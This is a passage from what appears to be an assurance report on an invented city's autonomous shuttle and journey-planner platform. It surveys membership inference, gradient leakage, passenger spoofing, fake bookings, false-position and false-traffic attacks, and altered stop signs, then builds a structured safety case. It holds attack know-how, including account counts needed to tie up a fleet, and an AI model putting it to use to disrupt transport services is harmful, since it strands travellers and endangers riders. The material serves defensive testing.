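With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate has a hit rate of at most 2.7%. This limit holds for every attacker, including one with unlimited computing power and methods not yet invented. If 1% of the candidates are patients, at most about 2.7% of the accusations can be right.

A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If each visit is a record with ε = 1, a traveller with 40 visits gets only ε = 40 overall, which is a meaningless limit. Guan and colleagues found that ε = 1 per visit barely hindered their attack, whose AUC stayed above 0.9 on both datasets. Even when the attacker knew only a tenth of the target's visits, the AUC on the phone records was 0.84. With ε = 1 for everything a person did in a day, the AUC fell below 0.55.

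That stronger setting requires much more noise. For the phone records, which allowed up to 20 visits a day, the noise changed each count by about 20 on average, compared with about 1 under the per-visit setting. An error of 20 hardly matters in a daily total of 5,000 passengers but makes an hourly count of three useless. The city can therefore protect its published figures with the least loss of accuracy by publishing fewer, larger totals.

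Models that make personal predictions lose far more accuracy. When Cai and colleagues trained a recommender with ε = 5 and δ = 0.001, the share of cases in which the right place was among its top ten suggestions fell from 71% to 4.97%. In the worst case, the resulting guarantee gives almost no protection, because it still allows an attack to reach a hit rate of 99.3% at a 1% false-alarm rate, though real attacks may be much less successful. Protecting only selected records, such as visits to home addresses, preserved more accuracy, but no defence they tried stopped all their attacks with only a small loss of accuracy.

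Mishra and colleagues saw the same pattern when they applied three protection methods to YJMob100K. Settings strong enough to protect people made the data unusable for analysis, while weaker settings that kept it useful left most of the privacy leaks in place.

A claim of differential privacy also needs checking. According to Bouras and colleagues, some published methods for trajectories rest on flawed proofs. *Learning to Attack* (2025) cites studies in which attackers recovered trajectories despite differential privacy. This is possible when a method adds noise to each location separately, because an attacker can use the connections between successive points to remove some of the noise. An assurer should ask for ε, δ and the protected unit, and still run an attack.

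### What federated learning protects

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each one trains the model on its own trip records and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. A break-in at the server therefore does not directly expose the trip records.

The updates can still reveal trips. Many mobility models keep a separate row of parameters for each place, and training on a trip mainly changes the rows for the places on it. A server that receives an update based on a few trips could see which rows changed. *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) presents the first attack designed to recover locations from such updates, and *Extracting Spatiotemporal Data from Gradients with Large Language Models* (2024) makes it more accurate by using knowledge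 of the road network. Organisations can add noise to their updates before sending them, a defence that *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning in Internet of Vehicle Applications* (2025) describes for trajectory prediction.

The finished model can also leak information about travellers, because it is still trained on everyone's records. *Privacy-Preserved Taxi Demand Prediction System Utilizing Distributed Data* (Ozeki, Yonekura et al., 2024) tested for such leaks using about 17,000 trips from five Japanese taxi operators. Its federated system, CC-Net, resisted a membership inference attack considerably better than a model trained on the raw data. The study did not test whether trips could be reconstructed from the updates, and it reported the attack's overall success rate, not its hit rate at a low false-alarm rate.

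They also tried federated learning with differential privacy. It defended well against the attack, but its forecasts were worse than those of a model trained only on one operator's data. An operator in that position would get better forecasts by training its own model, and would not have to share anything.

### Whether leakage is a reliability matter

A privacy leak is not, strictly speaking, a reliability failure. A hospital demand model could forecast perfectly while revealing every patient in its training data. Confidentiality is part of dependability, but an operator should measure a leak differently from a missed stop sign because the leak harms a person rather than a journey, may go unnoticed for years, and cannot be undone.

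Merging the two would also hide conflicts between them. Differential privacy reduces accuracy, as it did in the recommender. Conversely, Gupta and Passerone report that adversarial training and certified defences, which make a model harder to fool, tend to make it leak more about its training data. The extra leakage would matter for a detector trained on video of passengers, but hardly matters for one trained on public road signs.

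Leaks of travellers' data can make a transport service less reliable. An operator that discovers a leak may have to withdraw the model, leaving travellers without the service. People who fear being tracked may also withhold data that the service needs. Chu and colleagues cite research that classes drivers who switch off their GPS as an insider threat, because positioning and other services depend on it.

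A more direct argument is that memorisation is a sign of poor learning. Kouam and colleagues found that the more strongly a model had memorised a trajectory, the less accurate it tended to be on similar trips it hadn't seen. However, their magnitude score rises whenever the model does badly on those same trips, so some of this link is built into the measure. The link also does not show that reducing memorisation would improve the forecasts.

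The consequences are a good reason to include privacy in the city's assurance work, but as a claim of its own. For the journey planner, it might read:

*An attacker who can query the planner, and who knows a tenth of a traveller's trips, identifies no more than 1% of the travellers in its training data at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.*

The city should separately test how much the planner reveals about travellers with strict routines, because the average across all travellers could meet the limit even if the planner exposed most of the people who take the same trip to the same clinic every week.

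## Testing planners, dispatchers and signals for gaming by their users

The city's journey planner is easy to game because it relies on profiles and satisfaction ratings that nobody checks. Other transport systems have similar weaknesses. Traffic signals may use the positions that vehicles transmit without checking them, dispatchers may do the same with the positions that drivers report, and booking systems usually process every order as if the customer wants a ride.

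### Why it pays to lie to a planner

Engineers often model this kind of planner as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. As in the reinforcement-learning planner described at the start, the state s consists of profile, satisfaction and congestion, the action a is the journey offered, and the reward is a measure such as profit. The process adds a transition probability, P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability of reaching state s′ after offering journey a in state s. On a five-level scale, a good journey might raise the traveller's satisfaction from 3 to 4, and a bad one might lower it to 2.

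The planner never observes the whole true state s. Sensors can measure congestion, but the profile and the satisfaction rating come from the traveller. The planner therefore works with a reported state ŝ and offers the journey a with the highest estimated value Q(ŝ, a). The traveller's later behaviour still depends on s. A traveller gains by lying whenever the journey offered for ŝ suits them better than the one offered for s.

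Suppose three people want the last shuttle seat. The planner estimates each person's retention gain, which is how much getting the seat would raise the probability that they keep using the service.

| Rider | True gain | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The planner gives the seat to C, for a predicted gain of 0.30. The actual gain is 0.05, while giving the seat to B would have gained 0.15. If a retained customer is worth €200 in future profit, the lie costs the operator (0.15 − 0.05) × €200 = €20. B loses the seat. A loses nothing, because A would have taken the bus anyway.

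Chu and colleagues point out that false reports also affect the planner's training. Suppose a share q of the reports claiming a gain of 0.30 comes from people like C, and the rest are true. The average true gain behind these reports is then 0.30 − 0.25q, which a planner that keeps learning from who returns will eventually learn. Once q exceeds 60%, the average falls below B's 0.15, and the planner ranks all such complaints below B. Lying then stops working, but travellers who really are about to leave no longer get the seat either.

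### The passenger spoofing attack

In the passenger spoofing attack by Chu and Guo, a reinforcement-learning program requests a journey with the same origin and destination as an honest traveller, but gives a false profile and satisfaction level. It then observes the result and adjusts its next report. In simulations based on New York City data, the attack cut the system's profit by about 70%.

A later version, *Multi-agent reinforcement learning-based passenger spoofing attack on Mobility-as-a-Service*, added a synthetic network and several cooperating programs that took account of where the other attackers and the travellers were. Cooperation strengthened the attack, which could cut profit by 70% and passenger satisfaction by 50%. The attack was effective within about two nodes (points on the network, such as stops or zones) of a trip's origin or destination.

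These programs learned to do damage, whereas most real liars would only want a better journey and would stop once they had the seat. The 70% is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast. It also depends on how many of the travellers are false and how readily the planner accepts their claims. The two-node range is perhaps more useful to the city, because it suggests that a few liars in one neighbourhood could do serious harm there while barely affecting the citywide average.

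### Inverse learning

Inverse learning reverses reinforcement learning by inferring the reward that would explain observed actions. Chu and colleagues note that an attacker can use it to learn the planner's objective and then game the system, though the attacker often needs some prior knowledge of the model.

For example, the planner might score each rider as V × retention gain + profit on the trip, where V is the value it puts on keeping a customer. An observer sees it choose a rider with a gain of 0.15 and a profit of €2 over one with a gain of 0.05 and a profit of €10:

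0.15V + 2 > 0.05V + 10, so V > €80

On another day, the planner prefers a rider with a gain of 0.05 and a profit of €14 to one with a gain of 0.15 and a profit of €2:

0.05V + 14 > 0.15V + 2, so V < €120

After two decisions, the observer knows that V lies between €80 and €120. A real outsider couldn't see the gains and profits directly and would need many more observations. But the outsider only needs a good idea of which claims win seats, not the exact value of V. Testers can measure this exposure by giving someone the records of 10, 100 and 1,000 decisions and checking how often they correctly predict who gets the next seat.

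Attackers don't have to work out a platform's rules if the platform must publish them. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) used language models to simulate self-interested ride-hailing drivers who know the platform's rules for rebalancing, which means moving empty cars to where it expects demand. The passengers' requests were fixed in advance, so the experiments don't show how passengers would exploit the same information. An assurer should assume that users know the rules, and treat any difficulty in learning them as only a delay.

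### False demand and false traffic

Attackers can game navigation apps with fake trips. *PRADA* (Yang, Lei and Zhu, 2025) analyses an attacker who wants more real drivers on one road, perhaps to bring customers to a business. The attacker invents trips that use the alternative roads. The app then predicts that those roads will be crowded and sends real drivers down the target road. This PRADA is unrelated to the tool of the same name for detecting model extraction.

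In a test on a network based on Sioux Falls with 40 real drivers, fewer than 35 invented trips raised the expected number of real drivers on the target road from 12 to 20. Spreading the same number of invented trips evenly or at random had less effect on the network as a whole, although traffic on some individual roads changed more. Roads that were part of every possible route were unaffected.

In another example, a small network built for illustration, the attack cut the total travel time of 30 drivers from 120 to 105 by steering them away from a shortcut that had been slowing everybody down. A tester who looked only at total travel time would have recorded an improvement, even though the attacker controlled the routes.

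Vehicles can collude at traffic signals by transmitting false data. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Attack Sequence Generation Model Based on Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained vehicles to do this in the traffic simulator VISSIM, at one junction and at several, with each vehicle seeing only part of the traffic. The joint attack caused 15% more delay than an attack by a single vehicle, with a 40% lower attack ratio, which they take as a sign that it is harder to notice.

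Both figures use the single-vehicle attack as the baseline, so they don't measure how much worse the joint attack is than normal traffic. If one vehicle's false reports raised the average delay from 40 to 44 seconds, a joint attack that added 15% would raise it to about 51 seconds, or 27% above normal. If one vehicle had raised it to 60 seconds, the joint attack would raise it to 69. The city should compare its own results with a run in which every vehicle sends true reports.

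### False positions in a fleet

Francos, Garces and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, studied a fleet in which some vehicles report false positions. The dispatcher matches free vehicles to waiting passengers and recalculates the matches at every time step until each pickup. A vehicle that falsely reports a position next to a passenger is assigned the job but never arrives. An honest vehicle that was already on its way loses the job and turns back, wasting its trip.

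A simple capacity calculation gives a first limit on how many liars a fleet can tolerate. The policy is stable, in the sense that the queue doesn't grow forever, only if the vehicle time that passengers need is no more than the time the fleet can supply. Suppose demand on the city platform keeps 40 of the 50 shuttles fully occupied. If a share F of the shuttles does no work, the condition is

50 × (1 − F) ≥ 40, so F ≤ 20%

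If the honest shuttles waste 10% of their time on cancelled jobs, the condition becomes 50 × (1 − F) × 0.9 ≥ 40, and the fleet can tolerate only five misbehaving shuttles instead of ten. *STAIR* explains that the wasted time is very hard to calculate in advance because the constant reassignments depend on what the liars do. Testers therefore have to simulate it.

The study also found that a fleet can meet the usual definition of stability and still provide terrible service, for example when several hundred passengers are always waiting but the queue never gets longer. Francos, Garces and colleagues call this degenerate stability. They gave each request a time limit, after which it counts as cancelled, and included cancellations in the cost. Using this measure on San Francisco taxi data, they found that the common dispatch method became unstable under attack.

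The test deliberately uses powerful attackers. They know who is lying and how the dispatcher works, and they can claim to be anywhere on the map at each step because nothing checks their positions. A rule rejecting any vehicle that reports crossing the city in a minute would stop the crudest version of the attack. The city should repeat the test with that rule in place, using attackers who report only plausible movements.

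Outsiders can also falsify a fleet's positions by broadcasting fake satellite signals. *Location Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Fleets* (Yang, Estornell and Vorobeychik) simulates this on a Manhattan road network with real congestion data. In one set of results, ten fixed devices made the journeys of 20 cars 72% longer, whereas ten placed at random added 2%. Another table in the paper gives 52% for what appears to be the same set-up. The paper also reports increases of 100% to 180% when new requests keep arriving, but the table it cites for this result is labelled as a different experiment. Random placement had a much smaller effect throughout, so a test with randomly chosen false data would greatly underestimate a planned attack.

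### Bookings that nobody intends to use

Taxi companies have accused each other of this attack for years. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *GetTaxi Blames Rival Uber for Denial-of-service Attack* (2014) reports that Gett counted nearly 200 false bookings in New York from about a dozen people, whom it believed to be Uber employees. They cancelled once the driver was on the way or had arrived, and Uber then texted the drivers, inviting them to switch. Later that year, Lyft alleged that 177 Uber employees had ordered and cancelled more than 5,000 rides, according to WRVO (2014). Both counts come from Uber's competitors. In the Lyft case, CNN saw nothing to suggest that Uber's head office had commissioned the cancellations or knew about them.

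*Adversarial booking attack for autonomous on-demand mobility services* (Lei and Ukkusuri, 2024) simulates a more calculated version using New York trip records. The attacker controls multiple accounts and knows where the empty cars are. It chooses pickup points to reduce the number of real passengers who get a car, and sometimes also to draw traffic into a congested area. Each false booking lasts three minutes, the assumed limit for cancelling without a fee.

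Lei and Ukkusuri tested morning, evening and night periods on three working days. Each run lasted 90 minutes, with the attack in the middle 30. The simulated platform allowed each account one request at a time and made it wait five minutes after each cancellation. The strategy aimed only at passenger matches did the most damage in most cases, but the congestion strategy could be worse in the evening. Lei and Ukkusuri conclude that a limited number of accounts could still reduce service significantly, and that showing empty cars' positions in real time adds to the risk.

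The platform's limits roughly determine how many accounts an attacker needs. If a booking holds a vehicle for h minutes and the account must then wait w minutes, K accounts can hold about K × h / (h + w) vehicles at a time. With h = 3 and w = 5, an attacker needs about 134 accounts to hold all 50 of the city's shuttles. Raising the wait to 27 minutes would increase that to 500. Holding the whole fleet takes about 1,000 bookings an hour, so a €3 fee on every cancellation would cost the attacker €3,000 an hour.

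### False data and known rules

Some people game a system without telling it anything false. Since Waymo began its Denver service in September 2026, one man has pulled his car in front of its driverless taxis, boxed them in with traffic cones and thrown eggs at them. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports more than 30 incidents. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) explains that the cars treat cones as marking areas they must not enter. The man's car belongs to a company that supplies Lyft drivers, who compete with Waymo, but his motive is unknown.

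The cameras correctly recognise real cones, so better perception would not help. The man relies on a known rule that is sensible at roadworks. A company representative cited by Tangermann put the total cost to Waymo at about $2,000. The district attorney's office declined to press charges because there was no damage. In early December, Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reported that police were still unsure whether they could charge him. The city cannot assume that the law will deter people from stopping its shuttles this way.

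The distinction between false data and known rules determines which defence can work:

| Case | What the system receives | False data? | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings by a rival's staff | Orders from people who don't want a ride | Yes, about intent | Cancellation fees, account limits |
| Residents who invent jams on Waze to keep traffic away | Reports of congestion that doesn't exist | Yes | Comparison with measured speeds |
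| Simon Weckert's wagon of 99 phones | Real phones that really are moving slowly | No, but the map wrongly treats them as cars | Detecting phones that travel together |
| Cones around a driverless taxi | An accurate image of real cones | No | Remote help, a way to verify roadworks |

Yang, Lei and Zhu mention the Waze case as a real example. Drivers who all logged off at once to create a shortage and raise the fare would also be using a known rule without false data. If fifty people ordered driverless cars to the same address without intending to ride, their orders would be false even though the address was real. Checking addresses or positions would not stop either group.

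### Running the test

The test needs a simulator that runs the planner's actual software, because a small difference in the rules may create or remove an opportunity to cheat. Testers simulate the same day twice, once with everyone honest and once with some users colluding, and compare the results for the other users. Colluders who are real travellers must make the same trips in both runs. Otherwise, the test measures the effects of extra demand as well as lying. Invented travellers should appear only in the run with collusion.

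Testers should then change one factor at a time:

| Factor | Example settings | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of colluders | 1, 10, 100 | Whether each one does more harm when they cooperate |
| Share of users | 100 colluders among 2,000 or 10,000 travellers | Whether a larger service absorbs the attack |
| Budget | Nothing, €100, €1,000; few or many accounts | What it costs to exceed the acceptable harm |
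| Knowledge | A guess, the published rules, a copy of the planner | How much the operator depends on secrecy |
| Location | Across the city or on one street | Whether the average hides local harm |

In each setting, testers should try random lies as a control and search for the most harmful lies. A learning program can do the search, as in Chu and Guo's work. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Assessing False-Data Injection Attacks on Transportation Networks* applies a similar method to navigation apps, using a hierarchy of learning agents. Testers should run the search once for a selfish attacker, who wants a better journey, and once for a destructive attacker, who wants to make everyone else's journey worse.

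The main results are honest users' waiting times, cancelled requests and satisfaction, both on average and in the worst-affected district. Testers should also record how much the liars gain. A planner's rule is incentive-compatible if no traveller can ever get a better journey by lying when all the others are honest. The largest gain that testers find from any lie shows how far the planner is from that standard.

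With little extra effort, testers can also run a planner that ignores satisfaction reports. If it serves honest travellers better than the real planner does when 2% of users lie, the reports do more harm than good at that level of lying, and the operator should rely on other data.

A planner that keeps learning must also go through at least one round of retraining during the test. The testers can then stop the lies and measure how long the service takes to recover. For the city, the resulting claim might be:

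*If up to 100 accounts submit whatever reports they like for a month, the average wait of honest travellers rises by no more than one minute, and the average in any district by no more than three.*

Chance differences between days can hide an effect of that size. Suppose the difference in average wait between the honest and dishonest runs varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. Over 64 simulated days, the average difference then has a margin of error of about 2 × 2/√64 = 0.5 minutes. An average increase of 0.4 minutes would support the one-minute limit, because the upper end of the range is 0.9 minutes. An increase of 0.8 minutes would not, because the range would extend to 1.3 minutes.

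The simulated travellers are a weaker point than the statistics. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* suggests using language models to represent passengers, but only after researchers have compared the models' behaviour with real data. Real people may lie less than a program that tries every option, or they may share a trick on social media that the program never found. The city should use the simulation to find weaknesses and then audit real complaints to see whether anyone exploits those weaknesses.

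### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to verify what users report. In the invented case, trip records might show that rider C's recent journeys were all on time, which would make a retention gain of 0.30 implausible. But this check needs detailed records of where C went, and keeping them adds to the privacy risk. A planner can often reduce that risk by checking only whether the journey in the complaint was late. It cannot verify feelings this way, since a traveller may be unhappy about a rude driver on a punctual bus.

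Suppose the planner estimates each rider's gain from past behaviour and caps the amount a complaint can add to that estimate at 0.08. C's estimate then rises from 0.05 to 0.13, and the seat goes to B. The cap also limits the effect of complaints from honest travellers who suddenly become dissatisfied, so the operator should choose its size by testing it on both these travellers and those who game the planner.

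Route recommendations can have a similar cap. Yang, Lei and Zhu limit how far a new recommendation p may move from the previous one, p°:

D(p ‖ p°) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / pᵢ°) ≤ T

Here pᵢ is the share of drivers sent along route i, and T reflects how much the user trusts the app. If the app used to send 60% of drivers along one of two roads and false demand would push that to 90%, D is about 0.23. With T = 0.1, the share could rise only to about 81%. In the simulation, this limit reduced the attack's impact more effectively than a simpler method, which gave each driver the new recommendation with 50% probability and halved the impact. Both methods also slow the response to a real road closure.

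Chu and colleagues warn that attackers with more malicious clients are more successful. One defence is to make extra accounts harder to get by requiring a verified phone number or payment card for each, but this may exclude travellers who have neither. Cancellation fees also make attacks more expensive. *Resiliency of Mobility-as-a-Service Systems to Denial-of-Service Attacks*, which calibrated its model on a billion taxi rides, found that fees and better security can remove the economic incentive for an attack. These measures would not deter someone who is willing to lose money to cause disruption.

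Incentive-compatible rules remove the selfish reason to lie. A city could give every traveller the same number of priority credits each month and let them bid for scarce seats, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a seat is worth 4 credits to A, 6 to B and 1 to C. If all three bid honestly, B wins and pays 4. If C bids 10 instead, C wins but pays 6 credits for a seat worth only 1 to C.

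Such a scheme has its own weaknesses. Friends can agree to bid low. Someone with five accounts has five times the credits, so the city would still need identity checks. Travellers with credits left at the end of the month may also bid more than a seat is worth to them. Because the seat goes to the person who wants it most, the operator can no longer use it to keep the customer it is most likely to lose.

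In 2024, Chu and colleagues called the mitigation of gamification attacks "still under-explored". They suggested training the planner on false reports, much as developers train image models on attacked images, but warned of an arms race. Since then, the clearest progress has been in routing and dispatch. One advance is the limit on changing recommendations. Another is *Provably Stable Multi-Agent Routing with Bounded-Delay Adversaries in the Decision Loop* (Francos, Garces and Gil, 2025), which derives conditions on fleet size and the share of hostile vehicles under which the number of waiting requests stays bounded. Its hostile vehicles delay passengers by a limited amount, a milder attack than in *STAIR*, where they never pick anyone up.

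Incentive-compatible design has advanced less. In October 2026, *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* still described the next step as rebalancing rules that would make drivers' own best moves match the platform's. None of the defences in these studies was built for a planner that learns from travellers' satisfaction ratings, like the one Chu and Guo attacked. Until someone tests a defence for such a planner, the safest course for the city is to use ratings to guide general improvements to the service, and to decide who gets the last seat using data that the travellers competing for it cannot simply make up.

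## Building the assurance case

The city has a claim and a test for each attack, but somebody still has to decide whether the platform may carry passengers. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases and security cases are assurance cases about those particular properties.

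The argument is necessary because readers can't tell from a test result alone which claim the city bases on it, or why. For example, "no misses in 60 passes" could refer to one altered sign or to 60 different ones.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Version 3, set out in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), has six main symbols:

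| Symbol | Shape | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | A shuttle misses an altered stop sign on no more than 5% of passes |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How lower claims support a higher one | Argument over each kind of attack |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Track test report |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information needed to interpret a claim | Map of the shuttle routes |
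| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author leaves unsupported | People alter no more than ten signs a year |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a choice | Missed stop signs can kill |

Arrows with solid heads lead from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads lead to context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a claim means nobody has developed its support yet. The arrows may not form loops, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly. An assumption applies to everything below the point where the author attaches it, so a bad one near the top can undermine the whole case.

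Anyone who draws several lower claims supporting a higher one in the diagram is asserting that together they are enough to establish it, which may be wrong. For example, "the camera reads the sign" and "the brakes work" do not establish that the shuttle stops, because stopping also depends on the planner between them. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that using the notation does not make an argument true.

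Authors usually start by stating a claim and work downwards. They define its terms, choose and justify a strategy, and break the claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. They can also work upwards from the evidence, which is a good way to see how little a result supports.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) specifies what evidence a trained model needs, which GSN doesn't do because it can express any argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six stages, each with a reusable argument pattern. The method's web page, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, has no announcement of a second version.

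Their worked example is a stop-sign detector. It covers weather, light and damage but not attackers, so the last column below lists what the city would have to add.

| Stage | What happens | Stop-sign example | Addition for attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Engineers decide which safety requirements the model must meet | Detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres | Describe the attacker |
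| 2. Requirements | They turn these into measurable targets for performance and robustness | An accuracy score (mean average precision) of at least 0.90, including in fog, rain and glare | Set a limit on misses of altered signs |
| 3. Data | They check that the data is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete | Remove German signs that don't apply to a vehicle in the UK | Check for poisoned examples |
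| 4. Learning | Developers train several models, choose one and log their reasons | Weigh missed signs against false ones | Log the effects of adversarial training |
| 5. Verification | A separate team tests the model on data the developers haven't used | Find the level of fog at which the detector fails | Search for patterns that fool the finished model |
| 6. Deployment | Engineers test the model in the vehicle and plan how to monitor it | Retest after compressing the model to fit the vehicle's computer | Repeat the attacks on the compressed model |

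Requirements per frame need careful reading, because if a developer calculates the 95% across all signs together, a detector could miss one sign in every 20 completely and still pass. The example also limits false stop signs to less than 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, that still allows almost 18 false detections a minute, so the vehicle depends on later components to discard them.

The robustness targets include signs that are half obscured, for example by a branch. A detector that meets them may still fail against a few well-chosen stickers, even though the city's claim limits the attacker to covering a quarter of the sign.

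Attackers also complicate the fifth stage, verification. AMLAS keeps the test data away from the developers so that verification is independent. But testers design an adaptive attack against the finished model, so they can't prepare it in advance. The city therefore needs independent testers as well as separate data.

AMLAS suits the shuttles' detector better than the journey planner because it mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, while the planner uses reinforcement learning. Festor and colleagues have applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses for sepsis patients, but Paterson and colleagues list a proper extension to such systems as future work. AMLAS also deals only with safety, so the city needs separate arguments about travellers' privacy and fair access to seats.

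### What UL 4600 asks for

AMLAS covers one component, while UL 4600 covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product. UL 4600's current edition, the third, added driverless trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

UL's standard *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for vehicles that operate without human supervision. The argument must include any infrastructure, services and support that safety depends on. For the city, that means the route maps, the remote operators and the road crews who replace altered signs.

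UL 4600 lists prompts, which are topics for the developer to consider. The lists are deliberately incomplete, and developers have to add whatever matters for their own vehicle and its operating conditions. Meeting the requirements is necessary but may not be sufficient, so a completed checklist does not prove that a case is sound. The independent assessor has had a more substantial role since the second edition.

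Security is largely outside the standard's scope, although the standard requires a security plan and includes some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles. It does cover physical attacks, such as damage to sensors, and reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse. A film stuck over a camera therefore belongs in the safety case. An altered stop sign probably does too, since researchers have publicised such attacks for years. Copying the detector to design the altered sign would fall under the security plan, so two parts of the same attack could be covered in different documents by different authors.

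### The case for the city platform

The top claim for the invented platform might be:

*For the next 12 months, the platform is acceptably dependable for passenger service on its mapped routes, including under the attacks described in this case.*

The city argues first over ordinary service and then over each attack:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service: a shuttle misses no more than 1 stop sign in 100,000 | 300,000 encounters without a miss | The test conditions resemble later service |
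| Evasion: a shuttle misses an altered sign on no more than 5% of passes, and a crew restores the sign within a day | Repeated passes of the most effective signs found; repair records | People alter no more than ten signs a year |
| Extraction: stickers designed on an outsider's copy raise the miss rate by no more than one percentage point over stickers designed on a public detector | A surrogate comparison test | Outsiders can't get a working shuttle computer |
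| Inference: an attacker identifies no more than 1% of travellers in the planner's training data, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% | Membership inference tests with at least 3,000 non-members, and separate results for people with strict routines | The attacker knows no more than a tenth of a traveller's trips |
| Gamification: colluding accounts add no more than one minute to honest travellers' average wait, and three in any district | Simulations of 64 days, with and without the most harmful lies found | One attacker controls no more than 100 accounts |

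The top claim needs all five, so an excellent privacy result can't make up for a bad one on stop signs. It also assumes that these are the only attacks that matter. The city's threat analysis partly supports this assumption, but the table omits poisoning, even though the planner retrains on reports that anyone can falsify. The city should add a poisoning claim to the diagram with a hollow diamond under it, so that readers can see the gap.

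### The evasion branch in full

The evasion claim breaks down into four smaller ones:

- E1: The most effective altered sign that testers can find makes a shuttle miss it on no more than 5% of passes.
- E2: The testers searched at least as hard as the attacker in the claim could.
- E3: The software, cameras, speeds and lighting in the tests match those in service.
- E4: A road crew restores each altered sign within one day.

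Suppose the shuttles' developer offers this evidence for E1:

| Evidence | Why it looks strong | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A published sticker attack failed in all three runs | No successes at all | The true miss rate for that sign could still be as high as 63% |
| The fleet passed 300,000 signs without a miss | A very large sample | Nothing about altered signs |
| Testers made 60 different altered signs, and the shuttle read each one correctly on a single pass | 60 trials are enough for a 5% limit | The average sign is within the limit, but a sign that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing on its only pass |
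| A certified defence covers 60% of test images | A mathematical proof | Protection against a patch much smaller than the stickers in the claim |

None of this establishes E1. Better evidence would start with a search that uses the shuttles' own model. The testers would then drive past each of the five most effective signs again, without counting the earlier results that led them to choose it. If a sign's true miss rate were 5%, the chance of 59 independent passes without a miss would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. Each sign therefore needs 59 passes without a miss, or 295 across all five. A sign with one miss needs 93 passes, and a sign with two needs 124.

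Testing five signs does not require a stricter threshold, because all five have to pass, and any sign above the limit would have less than a 5% chance of passing its own test. But the testers must fix the number of runs beforehand, because if they add runs after every disappointing result, they will approve signs above the limit more than 5% of the time.

For E2, the testers could show that the attack success rate stopped rising as they increased their effort, and that a second team found no stronger attack. For E3, they need a record of the exact software version and results from night passes at 40 km/h.

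The evidence for E4 can also mislead. Repair records might show that crews replaced every sign within six hours of a report, but the time in the claim starts when somebody alters the sign. If that happens on Friday evening and nobody reports it until Monday evening, shuttles pass the sign about 600 times, and a 5% miss rate produces 30 misses instead of 10. The city could shorten the delay by having shuttles report any mapped sign their cameras don't find.

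### Attacks that combine

In the invented surrogate test, the shuttles missed 4% of signs when the stickers were designed using a public detector, but 22% when they were designed using a copy of the shuttles' own model. E1 therefore holds only if the attacker has neither the model nor a good copy of it. The extraction branch has to support that condition.

A security team might judge copying by the business it would cost, rate the harm as moderate and accept the risk. That would be reasonable for a journey planner, but for the shuttles it would break a safety claim. Ten altered signs a year, each passed 200 times, cause 80 misses at a rate of 4% and 440 at 22%. The city was prepared to accept 100. If q is the probability that an attacker has a copy, the expected number of misses stays within that limit only if

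80(1 − q) + 440q ≤ 100, so q ≤ 5.6%

Nobody could show that the probability is that low. The city should therefore change the model's secrecy from an assumption in the evasion branch to a claim that the extraction branch has to support. Anyone who accepts a risk in the extraction branch can then see which safety claim that risk affects.

Other attacks can combine as well. Travel records from an inference attack could make false accounts look more realistic. False bookings could draw extra shuttles past an altered sign. If they doubled passes to 400 a day, ten signs would cause 200 misses a year, even though the miss rate never exceeded 5%.

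For every assumption in the branch covering one attack, the assurance case's author asks whether any of the other three attacks could make it false. With four attacks, this gives 12 ordered pairs, few enough to check one by one. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues built matrices that link attacks to stages of a system's life and to layers of its software. The city could make a similar grid with its assumptions down one side, then test the combinations that could injure someone.

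### Security patches and safety evidence

A successful security fix can also undermine a safety case. Suppose a supplier fixes a security hole in the software library that runs the shuttles' detector, and the new version rounds numbers slightly differently. The testers designed their five signs against the old version, so the 295 passes no longer show how the shuttles respond to the most effective sign. A patch can also slow the software. If checking that each camera frame is genuine adds 0.1 seconds, a shuttle at 40 km/h travels another 1.1 metres before it brakes.

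Installing the patch immediately makes the safety evidence out of date, but waiting leaves the system vulnerable. The city can reduce this conflict by recording which software each piece of evidence depends on. A patch to the ticketing app then requires no new driving tests. After a patch to the detector, engineers could replay recorded passes the same day and limit the shuttles to 20 km/h, which cuts their braking distance from 21 metres to about 5. Meanwhile, testers would search for new signs and repeat the 295 passes, which take about 15 hours at three minutes each.

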